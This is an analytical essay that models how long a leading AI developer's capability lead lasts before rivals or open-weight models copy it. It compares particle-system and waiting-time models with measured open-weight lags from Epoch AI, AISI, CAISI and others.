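Bérard and Gouéré (2008), in *Brunet-Derrida behavior of branching-selection particle systems on the line*, proved the formula for the speed shortfall for particles that always split in two. Benhabib and his co-authors cite this case, which corresponds to μ = 1, as the only one proven, but Mallein (2015), in *N-Branching random walk with α-stable spine*, had already extended the result to random numbers of offspring, which also covers smaller values of μ. Mercer (2026), in *Branching Brownian motion with rank-based selection and reaction-diffusion equations*, shows that the same shortfall can appear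 even if the weakest particle is not always the one removed. In this version, particles drift continuously instead of climbing rungs, and removal is random and depends on rank, as long as a group at the top is safe. This is reassuring because weak firms sometimes survive for years.

The typical spread L0 rests on simulations and a heuristic argument. Bérard and Gouéré did prove an upper limit on the spread when particles always split, which here means that every firm has a copier every period. After log₂ *N* + 1 periods (rounding the logarithm up), the leader and its copiers would outnumber the whole industry, so the worst surviving firm must be at least as high as the leader was at the start. No firm can have climbed more than one rung per period since then, so the gap can't exceed log₂ *N* + 1 rungs, or 15 rungs for 10,000 firms. Larger gaps are possible only if the leader sometimes goes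 uncopied.

Nobody has proved the timing of breakouts for the ladder itself. Brunet and Derrida's team said they had no mathematical proof and relied on four hypotheses supported by simulations. Maillard (2013), in *Speed and fluctuations of N-particle branching Brownian motion with spatial selection*, later proved the predicted statistics for the continuous version. The proof requires a special starting arrangement of the particles and covers only periods of about log³ *N*. It also uses the fact that the number of descendants of a breakout particle has a fat tail, with a chance of exceeding *x* that falls as 1/*x*. The distance the pack moves has a thin tail because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

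The shape of the pack took longer to establish. Berestycki and Tough (2024), in *Selection principle for the N-BBM*, proved that in the continuous version the shape approaches a single fixed curve as *N* grows. They also showed that the average spread is finite for every fixed *N*, which rules out a pack that keeps spreading out over time.

### Why the formulas fail for a handful of developers

Nearly all of these results describe what happens as *N* becomes very large. Benhabib and colleagues warn that the formulas may not be very accurate even with 10,000 or 100,000 firms. In the example with 10,000 firms, an excursion has to reach about 4.7 rungs beyond the usual tip to matter, which is not "well below" the typical spread of 7.3. Brunet and colleagues simulated a related particle model and had to add correction terms to match its speed. They fitted these terms to runs with more than 10³⁰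 particles, and the corrections were still sizeable.

With five developers and the same rates, L0 is 1.3 rungs. Breakouts would come about every two periods and take nearly as long to spread, so each would overlap with the next. The theory requires each breakout to finish spreading before the next one starts.

The speed formula is even more obviously wrong. For ten firms it gives 0.48 rungs per period, less than the 0.5 that a single firm achieves. For two firms it gives −1.9, although no firm in the model moves down the ladder.

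### Two developers, solved exactly

With only two developers, we don't need the approximations. Suppose the leader starts a period *n* rungs ahead, where *n* is at least two.

With probability μ, the follower fully copies the leader. The new gap is then one rung if the leader also climbed during that period and zero if it didn't.

With probability 1 − μ, no copying of the leader takes place. The gap then widens by one if only the leader climbs, which has probability *a*(1−*a*), and narrows by one if only the follower climbs, which is equally likely. Otherwise it stays the same. (A copy of the follower makes no difference, since it lands no higher than the follower and drops out.)

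In the long run, the probability of each gap must be the same before and after a period. For gaps of two or more this means

P(*n*) = (1−μ) × { [1 − 2*a*(1−*a*)] P(*n*) + *a*(1−*a*) [P(*n*−1) + P(*n*+1)] }.

Now suppose that each extra rung multiplies the probability by a constant *r*. Substituting P(*n*+1) = *r*P(*n*) and P(*n*−1) = P(*n*)/*r*, then rearranging, gives

*r* + 1/*r* − 2 = μ / ((1−μ) *a*(1−*a*)).

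If *r* solves this equation, so does 1/*r*. The probabilities have to add up to one, so we need the solution below one. With *a* = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1 and *r* is about 0.38.

Separate balance equations for gaps of zero and one complete the solution. The two developers are level 31% of the time, one rung apart 43%, two apart 16% and three apart 6%. The average gap is 1.1 rungs, twice what L0 would give for *N* = 2. The frontier advances by 0.58 rungs per period, because either developer can advance it when the two are level.

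*Evolution on a smooth landscape*, an earlier study of natural selection, describes similar behaviour for two individuals when mutations are rare. They travel together as a bound pair, nearly always on the same site or neighbouring ones.

If a period is a month, these are the same rates as in the one-follower race, where a gap of six or more rungs had a 13% chance. Here the chance is 0.6%. The main difference between the two models is that the follower here also invents.

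The table keeps *a* at 0.5 and makes copying rarer.

| Monthly chance of copying the leader | Average gap if the follower only copies | Average gap if both invent | Chance of a gap of six or more if both invent | Capability multiple per rung at which the average ratio becomes infinite, if both invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 rungs | 1.1 rungs | 0.6% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 10 rungs | 2.2 rungs | 8% | 1.6 |
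| 1% | 50 rungs | 5 rungs | 33% | 1.2 |

Dividing the chance of copying by four makes the average gap four times as large if the follower only copies, but twice as large if both developers invent. Between copies, a leader moves steadily away from a follower that only copies. Two equally good inventors separate only by luck, which partly cancels out, so the gap between them grows roughly as the square root of the time since the last copy.

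With two developers, the lead again has a thin tail when measured in rungs and a fat tail when measured as a ratio, and this now holds for gaps of any size. The exponent for the ratio is ln(1/*r*)/ln *s*. At 20% per rung and a 20% monthly chance of copying, the exponent is 5.3, so a ratio twice as large is about 39 times rarer. If the monthly chance of copying is 1%, the exponent falls to 1.1, and a ratio twice as large is only about half as likely. Whether the fat tail matters in practice therefore depends mostly on how often copying succeeds.

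The result is sensitive to the assumption that both developers are equally good at inventing. If the leader is better, the gap tends to grow between copies as well as changing at random. If the follower can't invent at all, the model gives the same longer gaps as the one-follower race.

With a third developer, the leader's advantage over the better rival tends to shrink even when the leader is far ahead and neither rival manages to copy it. The two rivals can still copy each other, so they behave exactly like the pair above and advance at 0.58 rungs per period, against 0.5 for the leader. The third-placed developer may take longer to catch up, because copying the leader once brings only one rival level with it.

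The model may still understate how much extra rivals help, because it fixes the chance that somebody copies the leader at μ per period, however many firms are trying. If two rivals each made an independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 36%.

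## How long the model says a capability stays exclusive

The fat tails so far have mostly been in capability ratios. Time behaves differently. With full copying at a constant rate, a lead in a new capability lasts until the follower's next copy, and the chance that this takes longer than *T* months is

e^(−μ*T*).

This works like the die game, which has a thin tail. Lead durations can also have a fat tail, but only if the copying rate is uncertain, varies between capabilities, or falls over time.

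### One follower at a constant rate

In the earlier example, the follower copies every five months on average, so μ is 0.2 per month. Five months is between two lags that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for 2026, when open-weight models trailed released closed models by four months overall and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

A lag isn't a lead duration, but in this version of the model the two have the same average. If the frontier grows smoothly, today's lag is the time since the last copy, and the lead on today's frontier is the time until the next one. Both average 1/μ. (They are also independent, so a short lag today is no sign that the current lead will be short.)

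Half of all leads then end within 3.5 months. About 9% last more than a year, and 0.07% more than three years. As with the die, a lead that has already lasted five months will last another five on average.

The formula doesn't include the frontier growth rate g, so if the leader starts climbing twice as fast, the gap widens but leads last exactly as long as before. A follower twelve rungs behind takes the same time, on average, to reproduce the newest rung as a follower one rung behind. Benhabib and colleagues write that the distance between the best and worst firms can occasionally become large, but they mean distance in productivity, and they expect laggards to close it by imitation after some time. Their result is not a forecast that one company might keep a dangerous capability to itself for decades.

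Under full copying, a single copy also ends every current lead. If the leader gains rungs in April, June and September and the follower copies it in October, leads of six months, four months and one month all end on the same day. These three lengths are not independent observations, because the same random event ended all three leads.

A step-by-step follower can produce the same durations. Take the earlier one who gains 0.7 rungs a month behind a leader gaining 0.5. When a new rung appears, this follower is 3.5 rungs below it on average, counting the new one, and needs five months to get there. The full distribution is the same too: exponential, with rate μ − λ, or 0.2 per month. (This is a standard result about queues. The rungs are the customers, the follower serves them in order, and a lead is the time one customer spends in the shop.)

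The step-by-step follower is much more sensitive to the leader's speed, though. If the leader speeds up from 0.5 to 0.6 rungs a month, the average lead doubles to ten months. At 0.7, leads get longer without limit. This follower also takes longer when it starts further behind. From six rungs behind, it needs 8.6 months on average, while the full copier still needs five.

In the step-by-step race, the time one developer stays in front does have a fat tail if both developers climb at the same average pace. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) describes a mechanism from Nassim Taleb with the same mathematics, in which a quantity moves up and down at random until it hits a floor. The median time remaining is three times the time already passed, so a developer who has been in front for a year has about even odds of staying there for three more. However, the follower can reproduce any particular capability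 long before it takes the lead.

### The first of several followers, and the last

If three followers each copy independently at a rate of 0.2 per month, their combined rate is 0.6 per month, so the first copy arrives after 1.7 months on average. With two followers left, the second copy takes another 2.5 months on average, and the third takes another 5. All three followers therefore have the capability after an average of 9.2 months.

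With more followers, the first copy arrives sooner and the last arrives later. With ten, the first copy takes half a month on average and the last takes 14.6 months. The time to the first copy is inversely proportional to the number of followers, while the time to the last grows only with the logarithm of that number.

If just one of the three followers publishes its weights, the first open-weight model still arrives after five months on average, and it is equally likely to be the first, second or third copy.

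The calculations so far assume that every follower copies the original leader. If followers can also learn from any other developer who has the capability, and each pair of source and follower has its own copying rate of 0.2 per month, the first copy still takes 1.7 months, but the last takes 4.6 months, half as long as before.

Followers may also learn from the same event, such as stolen weights appearing on the internet or an engineer giving an unusually frank conference talk. If all copying happened through such events, at the same overall rate, the three followers would succeed together. The table shows this case and one in which half of each follower's rate comes from shared events and half from its own efforts.

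| How the three followers learn | First copy | Second copy | Last copy | Chance that nobody has copied after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.7 months | 4.2 months | 9.2 months | 0.07% |
| Half through shared events | 2.5 months | 5 months | 7.5 months | 0.8% |
| Entirely through shared events | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months | 9% |

Each follower averages five months in every row, so the three dates in a row add up to fifteen months. If the first copy comes later, the second or third must therefore come earlier. Someone who counts rivals and assumes they work independently could underestimate the chance of a year-long monopoly by a factor of more than a hundred.

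### An uncertain copying rate

Nobody knows μ, and it probably varies by capability. Rivals might need only weeks to copy a trick that is visible in a model's answers, but years to copy one that depends on secret data.

The model can represent this by giving μ its own distribution. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice, with a density proportional to μ^(*k*−1) e^(−θμ). Here *k* sets how tightly the rates cluster, and θ, in months, sets their scale.

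For any given μ, the lead outlasts *T* with chance e^(−μ*T*). Multiplying this by the weight of that μ gives μ^(*k*−1) e^(−(θ+*T*)μ), the same curve with θ + *T* in place of θ. The area under such a curve is proportional to θ^(−*k*), or to (θ+*T*)^(−*k*) after the change, so the average over all possible rates is

P(lead > *T*) = (θ/(θ+*T*))^*k*.

This is the Lomax distribution, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) explains. Its tail is fat, meaning that for very long leads, doubling the duration divides the chance that a lead lasts that long by about 2^*k*.

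*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) gives a way to choose *k* and θ from a best guess for the average wait and a standard deviation for that guess. If *c* is the standard deviation divided by the guess, then *k* is 2 + 1/*c*², and θ is the guess times (1 + 1/*c*²). A guess of five months with a standard deviation of five months gives *k* = 3 and θ = 10 months.

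The average lead is still five months, but about 1% of leads now last more than three years, compared with 0.07% at a constant, known rate. The chance of a lead lasting more than a year barely changes, from 9.1% to 9.4%, and the median lead is shorter, at 2.6 months. With half as much uncertainty (*k* = 6 and θ = 25), 0.5% of leads last more than three years.

A lead's age now helps predict how much longer it will last. At the outset, there is an 8% chance that the capability is a hard one, meaning one that stays exclusive for more than ten months on average. If it is still exclusive after a year, that chance is 38%, and the expected remaining wait has risen from five months to eleven. Ord stresses that this can happen without any change in the capability itself. An observer may be learning that a fixed rate was low all along, or the easy cases may have dropped out of a mixed population and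 left the hard ones, and the mathematics is the same either way.

The fat tail depends on rates close to zero being possible. Suppose there are only two kinds of capability, equally common, with average waits of two and eight months. The overall average is again five months, and 0.6% of leads last more than three years, which is close to the gamma result. But only 0.03% last more than five years, compared with 0.3% under the gamma distribution, because only the eight-month kind lasts that long and its tail is thin. As Ord shows, any firm lower limit on the rate eventually produces an exponential tail.

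Other beliefs about μ make long leads much more likely. If μ could equally well be anything from zero to 0.4 per month, 7% of leads would last more than three years and the average lead would be infinite. Or suppose there is a 2% chance that nobody ever copies the capability, and otherwise μ is 0.2. If nobody has copied it after one year, the chance that nobody ever will is 18%, and after two years it is 71%. These answers differ so much because they depend on how often copying is nearly impossible, and the evidence on that is thinnest. Medians and 90th percentiles are safer than averages. Ord recommends caution with averages because durations far beyond anything in the data can determine them, and some unmodelled event may cut those durations short.

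If the uncertainty is more about the follower than the capability, it also gives the ratio a fatter tail. When the frontier doubles every six months, three years without a copy produces a 64-fold ratio, and this uncertainty raises the chance of that from 0.07% to 1%. It also makes the average ratio infinite at any positive growth rate.

Extra followers shorten the lead less when they all face the same unknown difficulty. *Estimating order scale parameters of two scale mixture of exponential distributions* (2025) gives the joint distribution of several waiting times that share one gamma-distributed factor. For three followers, it implies that the chance of no copy by time *T* is (θ/(θ+3*T*))^*k*. Having three followers multiplies *T* by three but leaves the power *k* unchanged. With *k* = 3 and θ = 10 months, the chance that nobody has copied after a year is 1%. If each follower's difficulty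 were a separate draw, the formula would be (θ/(θ+*T*))^(3*k*) and the chance would be 0.08%.

### Copying that gets harder or easier with time

The leader keeps advancing while the follower tries to copy it. If a wider gap makes copying harder, the copying rate falls during the lead, and the length of the lead can have a fat tail even when everyone knows exactly how the rate behaves. The discouraged followers in Olmstead-Rumsey's model are one reason to expect this.

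Suppose the two developers are level when the capability appears, and the leader climbs smoothly at 0.5 rungs a month. Let the follower's copying rate be

μ = 0.3/(1 + gap/5)

per month, so that it has fallen by half at five rungs. After *T* months the gap is *T*/2 rungs and the rate is 3/(10+*T*). The chance of no copy is e raised to minus the total rate accumulated so far. That total is 3 ln((10+*T*)/10), so

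P(lead > *T*) = (10/(10+*T*))³.

This is exactly the curve from the gamma example, although every lead here follows the same known rule.

The copying rate here eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, which is just slow enough that every lead ends. If the rate falls faster, its accumulated total can level off, and some leads then never end. Under Howitt's assumption that costs rise with the frontier, for example, a follower with a flat budget copies at a rate that shrinks as the frontier grows. If the rate starts at 0.2 per month and the frontier grows by 9% a month, the follower has an 11% chance of never copying the capability.

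That calculation applies to a follower who tries to copy everything the leader now has. A follower who wants only the original capability doesn't need to copy the rungs above it, and its chance of success should rise over time if Toner is right about falling costs.

If the rate falls more slowly than in inverse proportion to time, the tail eventually becomes thinner than any power law, though this may take a long time. For example, if the rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time and the average lead is five months, 2.2% of leads last more than three years, twice as many as in the gamma example. The gamma example's power law gives a larger share only for leads longer than about 18 years. For planning, it's therefore better to ask how likely a lead of a particular length is than whether the tail is fat.

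A rising copying rate has the opposite effect. If the rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, the chance of a lead longer than *T* is e^(−*cT*²/2), where *c* is how much the rate rises each month. In the table, *c* is 0.063, which makes the average lead five months again.

| Copying rate | Median lead | Longer than a year | Longer than three years | Average further wait after 5 months | Average further wait after a year |
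|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.5 months | 9.1% | 0.07% | 5 months | 5 months |
| Uncertain (*k* = 3, θ = 10) | 2.6 months | 9.4% | 1% | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| Rising from zero | 4.7 months | 1.1% | practically none | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |

In Benhabib and colleagues' model, a firm pays to catch up only once it is far enough behind. This threshold rule is an abrupt version of a copying rate that rises with the gap. Suppose a follower copies the moment it is five rungs behind, and the leader gains a rung every two months on average. The first rung the leader gains after being copied stays exclusive for eight months on average, and the fifth is copied immediately. A lead can therefore last very long only if the leader stalls before the fifth rung.

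Ord also considers a copying rate that is both uncertain and rising. If the rate grows as a power of time, and its scale is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the tail remains fat. If it grows in direct proportion to time, for instance, the chance of a lead longer than *T* falls as 1/*T*² when *T* is large. The fat tail disappears only if the rate grows exponentially. In the gamma example, a copying rate that doubles every year reduces the chance of a three-year lead from 1% to 0.04%.

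### What data could tell these cases apart

The spread of lead durations helps show whether the rate is constant. If it is, the standard deviation of the durations equals their average. The standard deviation is 1.7 times the average in the gamma example and about half the average with the rising rate in the table.

*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (Del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart, 2011) builds tests from this ratio of standard deviation to average. The tests apply the ratio both to a full sample and to the excess over a series of thresholds, where it should stay at one if the distribution is exponential. In simulations with 50 durations and a 5% allowed rate of false alarms, the best test detected a tail slightly thinner than the one in the gamma example 49% of the time and a slightly fatter one 59% of the time.

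Comparing how well the two curves explain the data gives a similar result. If the gamma example were true, each independent lead would multiply the odds favouring it over a constant rate by only 1.07 on average. Starting from even odds, five leads would typically bring the odds to about 1.4 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 42 leads.

Even thousands of durations couldn't show why a tail was fat, because a mixture of easy and hard capabilities can produce exactly the same curve as a copying rate that falls with the gap. Labour economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer find jobs at a lower rate, either because long unemployment hurts their chances or because the most employable people find work first. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) explains that durations alone can't separate these explanations, so it also uses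 how much notice workers had before they lost their jobs.

For AI, it would help to know the gap between leader and follower at the start of each lead, and when several followers reproduced the same capability. If capabilities differ in difficulty, one that takes the first follower a long time should take the others a long time too. If the gap is the obstacle, leads should last longer when the follower starts far behind, and a follower who has just caught up should copy the next capability quickly. Ord makes the related point that repeated experiments on a single object can reveal whether its own rate is falling.

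Researchers also have to count the leads that haven't ended yet. At a constant copying rate of 0.2 per month, 30% of the capabilities that appeared six months ago would still be exclusive. The other 70% would have an average lead of 2.4 months, less than half the true average of 5 months. If the rate is constant, researchers can estimate it by dividing the number of copying events by the total months spent waiting for them, including any wait still in progress.

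There are few independent leads. The post *How far behind are open models?* has about 110 durations from 17 benchmarks, but a single open release often crosses many thresholds at once. Although the post counts each pair of closed and open models only once per benchmark, the same pair can appear on several benchmarks, so there are far fewer than 110 separate copying events.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that five open-weight releases were between 64 and 175 days behind released closed models when their weights came out. At most four of them ended a lead, because Amazon's Ergo, the one 175 days behind, came out four weeks after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which already had a higher score.

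Adding older leads to enlarge the sample creates another problem if the copying rate has changed. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *are open models catching up*, finds that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before. Suppose three generations had average leads of eight, four and two months, and the leads in each followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The pooled sample would contain about three times as many leads of over two years as a sample with the same average and a constant copying rate. A researcher might mistake this for a fat tail and forecast some very long leads, even though the latest leads were the shortest.

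## Measured lags behind the frontier

By late 2026, most measurements put the best open-weight model two to seven months behind the best released closed model. The ladder model with full copying can produce about that average lag, but it also implies that a follower reaches the frontier every time it copies, while real open-weight models remain months behind it. Adding a fixed delay to the random wait makes the ladder model fit the data much better.

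### What the measurements found

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index, since January 2023. It put the average at four months and 8 points for January to May 2026.

Epoch calculates the 2026 figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It judges significance by resampling the test results many times and recalculating every score. The open model counts as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors the open model, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

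The 8-point gap fits the stricter figure better. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The change in the average lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, since one average covers almost three years and the other covers five months.

Raschka uses a slightly different measure, the lag on the day a model's weights become public. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, this index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. Epoch's index works similarly.

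The table sets Raschka's five lags beside the ones that follow from Epoch's dated scores, which run to August 2026.

| Open-weight model | Raschka's lag at release | Lag at release on Epoch's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days | 133 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days | no score yet |
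| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days | no score yet |

The two indices disagree most about DeepSeek-R1. On the Progress Index, R1 only matched the models OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. On Epoch's index it beat those models, so its lag runs from December, when OpenAI released o1. Kimi K3's lag on Epoch's scores would be even longer if Epoch dated the model from the release of its weights, as Raschka does, rather than from its announcement on 16 July.

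In cyber, AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. On these, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second is simulated network attacks such as "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, falling short of a closed model that was seven months older and had not led the field when it was new.

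AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months, so the cyber lag seems to have narrowed. AISI doesn't treat this as a forecast, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and it was unclear how soon open models would match them. In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months, based on its own index.

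### One model, many lags

The same open-weight model can look three weeks or seven months behind the frontier, depending on the test. GLM-5.2 is a good example because many people tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives both the US government's results and the developer's more flattering comparison.

| Who compared | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag on 16 June 2026 |
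|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All areas together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
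| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

Kimi K3 produced an even odder spread of lag estimates a month later. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's score. The post attributes the difference to the contents of the Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks (in which a model works with tools over many steps). On SemiAnalysis's tests, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model of the time, which would mean there was no lag. SemiAnalysis adds that its staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

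Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs, they scored 75% and 81%. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because the test is harder, which leaves more room for models to differ. But Epoch AI thinks open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones.

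Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, but he thinks it would be wrong to explain away their results this way, because the models also do well on plenty of obscure tests. At least one bias runs in the other direction, since AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly by making no special effort to get the best out of them.

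A model's score can change even within a single index. In October 2025, Epoch scored Kimi K2, released that July, at 134.8. By August 2026, with more test results included, its score was 140.6, while GPT-5's was still 150. The 5.8-point revision equals about five months of frontier progress.

All these lags leave out unreleased models. According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If internal models count, the lag is longer, because the frontier reached each level earlier. If closed developers start to hold models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if no follower improves.

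### The lag on release day

With full copying, a follower's lag falls to zero when it copies and then grows by one day per day until it copies again. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew at this rate, from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 to 93 days on 3 December, 29 days later. This is a very weak test of full copying, because the lag is today's date minus a fixed past date, so it must grow at this rate until a better open model appears, under any theory of copying.

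Release day is a better test, and full copying fails it because none of Raschka's five models was at the frontier when released. Their lags average 107 days, with a standard deviation of 46 days, or 0.43 of the average. If the lags were exponential, this ratio would be about one in a large sample. It tends to be a bit lower in small samples, but five independent exponential lags would give a ratio this low only about 5% of the time.

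Epoch's scores allow the same calculation with more models. Between July 2024 and July 2026, 15 open-weight models beat every earlier open model and scored higher than GPT-4 had at its launch in March 2023. Their lags at release ran from 33 to 229 days. The average was 135 days and the standard deviation 0.44 of that, almost the same ratio as Raschka's five. Fifteen independent exponential waits would be so even less than once in a thousand tries. (These lags aren't fully independent, because the same closed model is often the reference point for several open ones.)

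This doesn't yet refute a constant copying rate. A lag at release is the age of the level that the follower has just reached, whereas the model's exponential distribution applies to the time between copies and to lead durations. A follower could release models at random moments and still be exactly four months behind on every release day.

OpenAI's o3 shows how far apart these quantities can be. It was released on 16 April 2025 and scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, against 144.6 for the previous closed record. Over the rest of the year, four open-weight models in turn set open records between those two scores, so none of them reproduced o3. Their lags at release were 100, 166, 204 and 229 days, counted from o3's release because o3 was the first closed record above each of them. Kimi K2.5 reproduced o3 on 27 January 2026, after 286 days. Its own lag at release was only 173 days, because it had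 also passed o3's successor and its lag was therefore counted from GPT-5, the first closed record above it.

The waiting times are also too regular for a constant rate, though by a smaller margin. The 14 waits between the 15 open records averaged 52 days, with a standard deviation 0.6 times the mean. The shortest was 13 days and the longest 128. A constant rate would produce exponentially distributed waits, which would be this regular less than one time in twenty.

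Lead durations matter more for dangerous capabilities. Starting with GPT-4, 15 closed models set records that open-weight models had matched or passed by July 2026. Catching up took 201 days on average, with a standard deviation of half that. The shortest lead was GPT-4o's, at 71 days, and the longest was GPT-4's, at 497. If leads were exponentially distributed with the same average, about 30% of them, or four or five of the 15, would be shorter than 71 days, but none were.

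Only seven open releases ended those 15 leads, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent cases would be. Three later closed records were still unmatched at the start of August 2026, so the true average is probably somewhat above 201 days.

### A fixed delay plus a random wait

A simple correction is to assume that open-weight releases still arrive at random at rate μ, but that each one reaches the frontier as it stood a fixed time *d* earlier. This delay is the time a follower needs after the leader's model appears to work out what is new about it, reproduce that, train a model and release it.

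The lag on release day is then *d* instead of zero. A new capability is certain to stay exclusive for the length of the delay, and after that the follower's next release ends the lead. For any *T* longer than *d*,

P(lead > *T*) = e^(−μ(*T*−*d*)).

The average lead and the average lag on a random date are both *d* + 1/μ. The delay doesn't affect the spread, so the standard deviation of the leads is still 1/μ. The standard deviation therefore gives the average random wait, and subtracting it from the average lead gives the delay.

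For the 15 leads on Epoch's scores, this gives a delay of about 100 days and a random wait averaging about 100 more. Without GPT-4's very long lead, the delay is 118 days and the wait averages 62. The release dates provide a rough cross-check using the same scores. The average lag at release was 135 days, and the average wait between open records was 52. Together they make 187 days, close to the average lead.

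The table compares four months plus two with a purely random wait that has the same average.

| | Random wait averaging 6 months | 4-month delay, then a random wait averaging 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead | 4.2 months | 5.4 months |
| Chance that the lead ends within 3 months | 39% | none |
| Chance that it lasts more than a year | 14% | 2% |
| Average further wait after 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
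| Average further wait after 5 months | 6 months | 2 months |

Adding a delay to the model makes both very short and very long leads rarer. When GPT-4 is left out of the sample, the chance of a lead as long as GPT-4's is about 0.2%. When it is included, the chance is about 2% per lead, which is much more consistent with the one case observed in fifteen. Even the 2% is not very reassuring, because one such lead has already happened. Whether GPT-4's lead was a one-off in an immature industry or will happen again matters more than the exact length of the delay.

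The delay isn't fixed either, since lags at release vary by a factor of seven. Some of that variation is noise in the scores, and some must come from real differences between developers and between what they were trying to copy.

Followers may also fall short of the frontier because they copy one step at a time. But in a steady race, step-by-step copying also produces exponentially distributed lead durations, so it can't explain on its own why so few leads are short. The sizes of the steps don't settle whether followers copy this way. GLM-5.2 raised the open record by one point in June 2026. A month later, Kimi K3 raised it by more than five, passing three closed records but still finishing five points below the frontier.

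The correction leaves the fat tail of the capability ratio alone. If the frontier grows smoothly at rate *g*, the delay multiplies every ratio by e^(*gd*), so for any *x* above that minimum

P(ratio > *x*) = (*x*/e^(*gd*))^(−μ/*g*).

The exponent is still μ/*g*. If capability doubles every six months and the delay is four months, every ratio is about 1.6 times as large as before, so the smallest is about 1.6 instead of one.

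### Leads among closed developers

Closed developers overtake one another much faster than open-weight models catch up with them. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, and the next longest stay, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the top model changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay was about seven weeks.

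Seven weeks is too short an estimate of a company's lead, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. For example, OpenAI held first place from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four different models.

A more useful measure is how long each record stood before another developer reached the same score. By June 2026, rivals had matched 17 records set by closed models on Epoch's scores, after an average of 104 days. Half of these leads ended within 96 days. The shortest lasted 16 days, until OpenAI's o3 matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest was again GPT-4's, at 352 days. In one case an open-weight model caught up first, when DeepSeek-R1 passed the score of OpenAI's o1-mini before any other developer's closed model did.

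The standard deviation of these leads is 0.8 of their average, which is well within the range one would expect from exponential waits. So the simple model, with a constant rate and no delay, seems to describe the leading companies better than it describes open-weight followers. A likely reason is that the leading companies are all doing similar research at the same time. A company that is already most of the way to a result doesn't have to wait for its rival's release before it starts. (Successive records often differ by a point or two, however, and the error bars are several points wide, so some of the shortest leads may be noise.)

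### Whether the gap is closing

SemiAnalysis makes the boldest case that the lag is shrinking, claiming that the catching-up time halves in each generation. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to catch the first leading closed model of each. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after more than a year. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

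A trend based on three data points is fragile, and these three depend on some debatable choices. SemiAnalysis also measured GPT-5.2 in the third era, and open models took six months to pass it, which is well short of a halving. The first point depends even more on the choice of tests. Meta's Llama 2 was far below GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's tests in 2023, but on Epoch's index it matched the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo within five weeks of that version's release.

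The lag has shrunk in months but grown in releases, because the leading closed developers now release models more often. By SemiAnalysis's count, they released one every 120 days in the second era and every 51 days in the third. A follower that took 8.5 months to catch up in the second era was therefore about two releases behind by the time it did, while one that takes 4.8 months in the third is about three behind.

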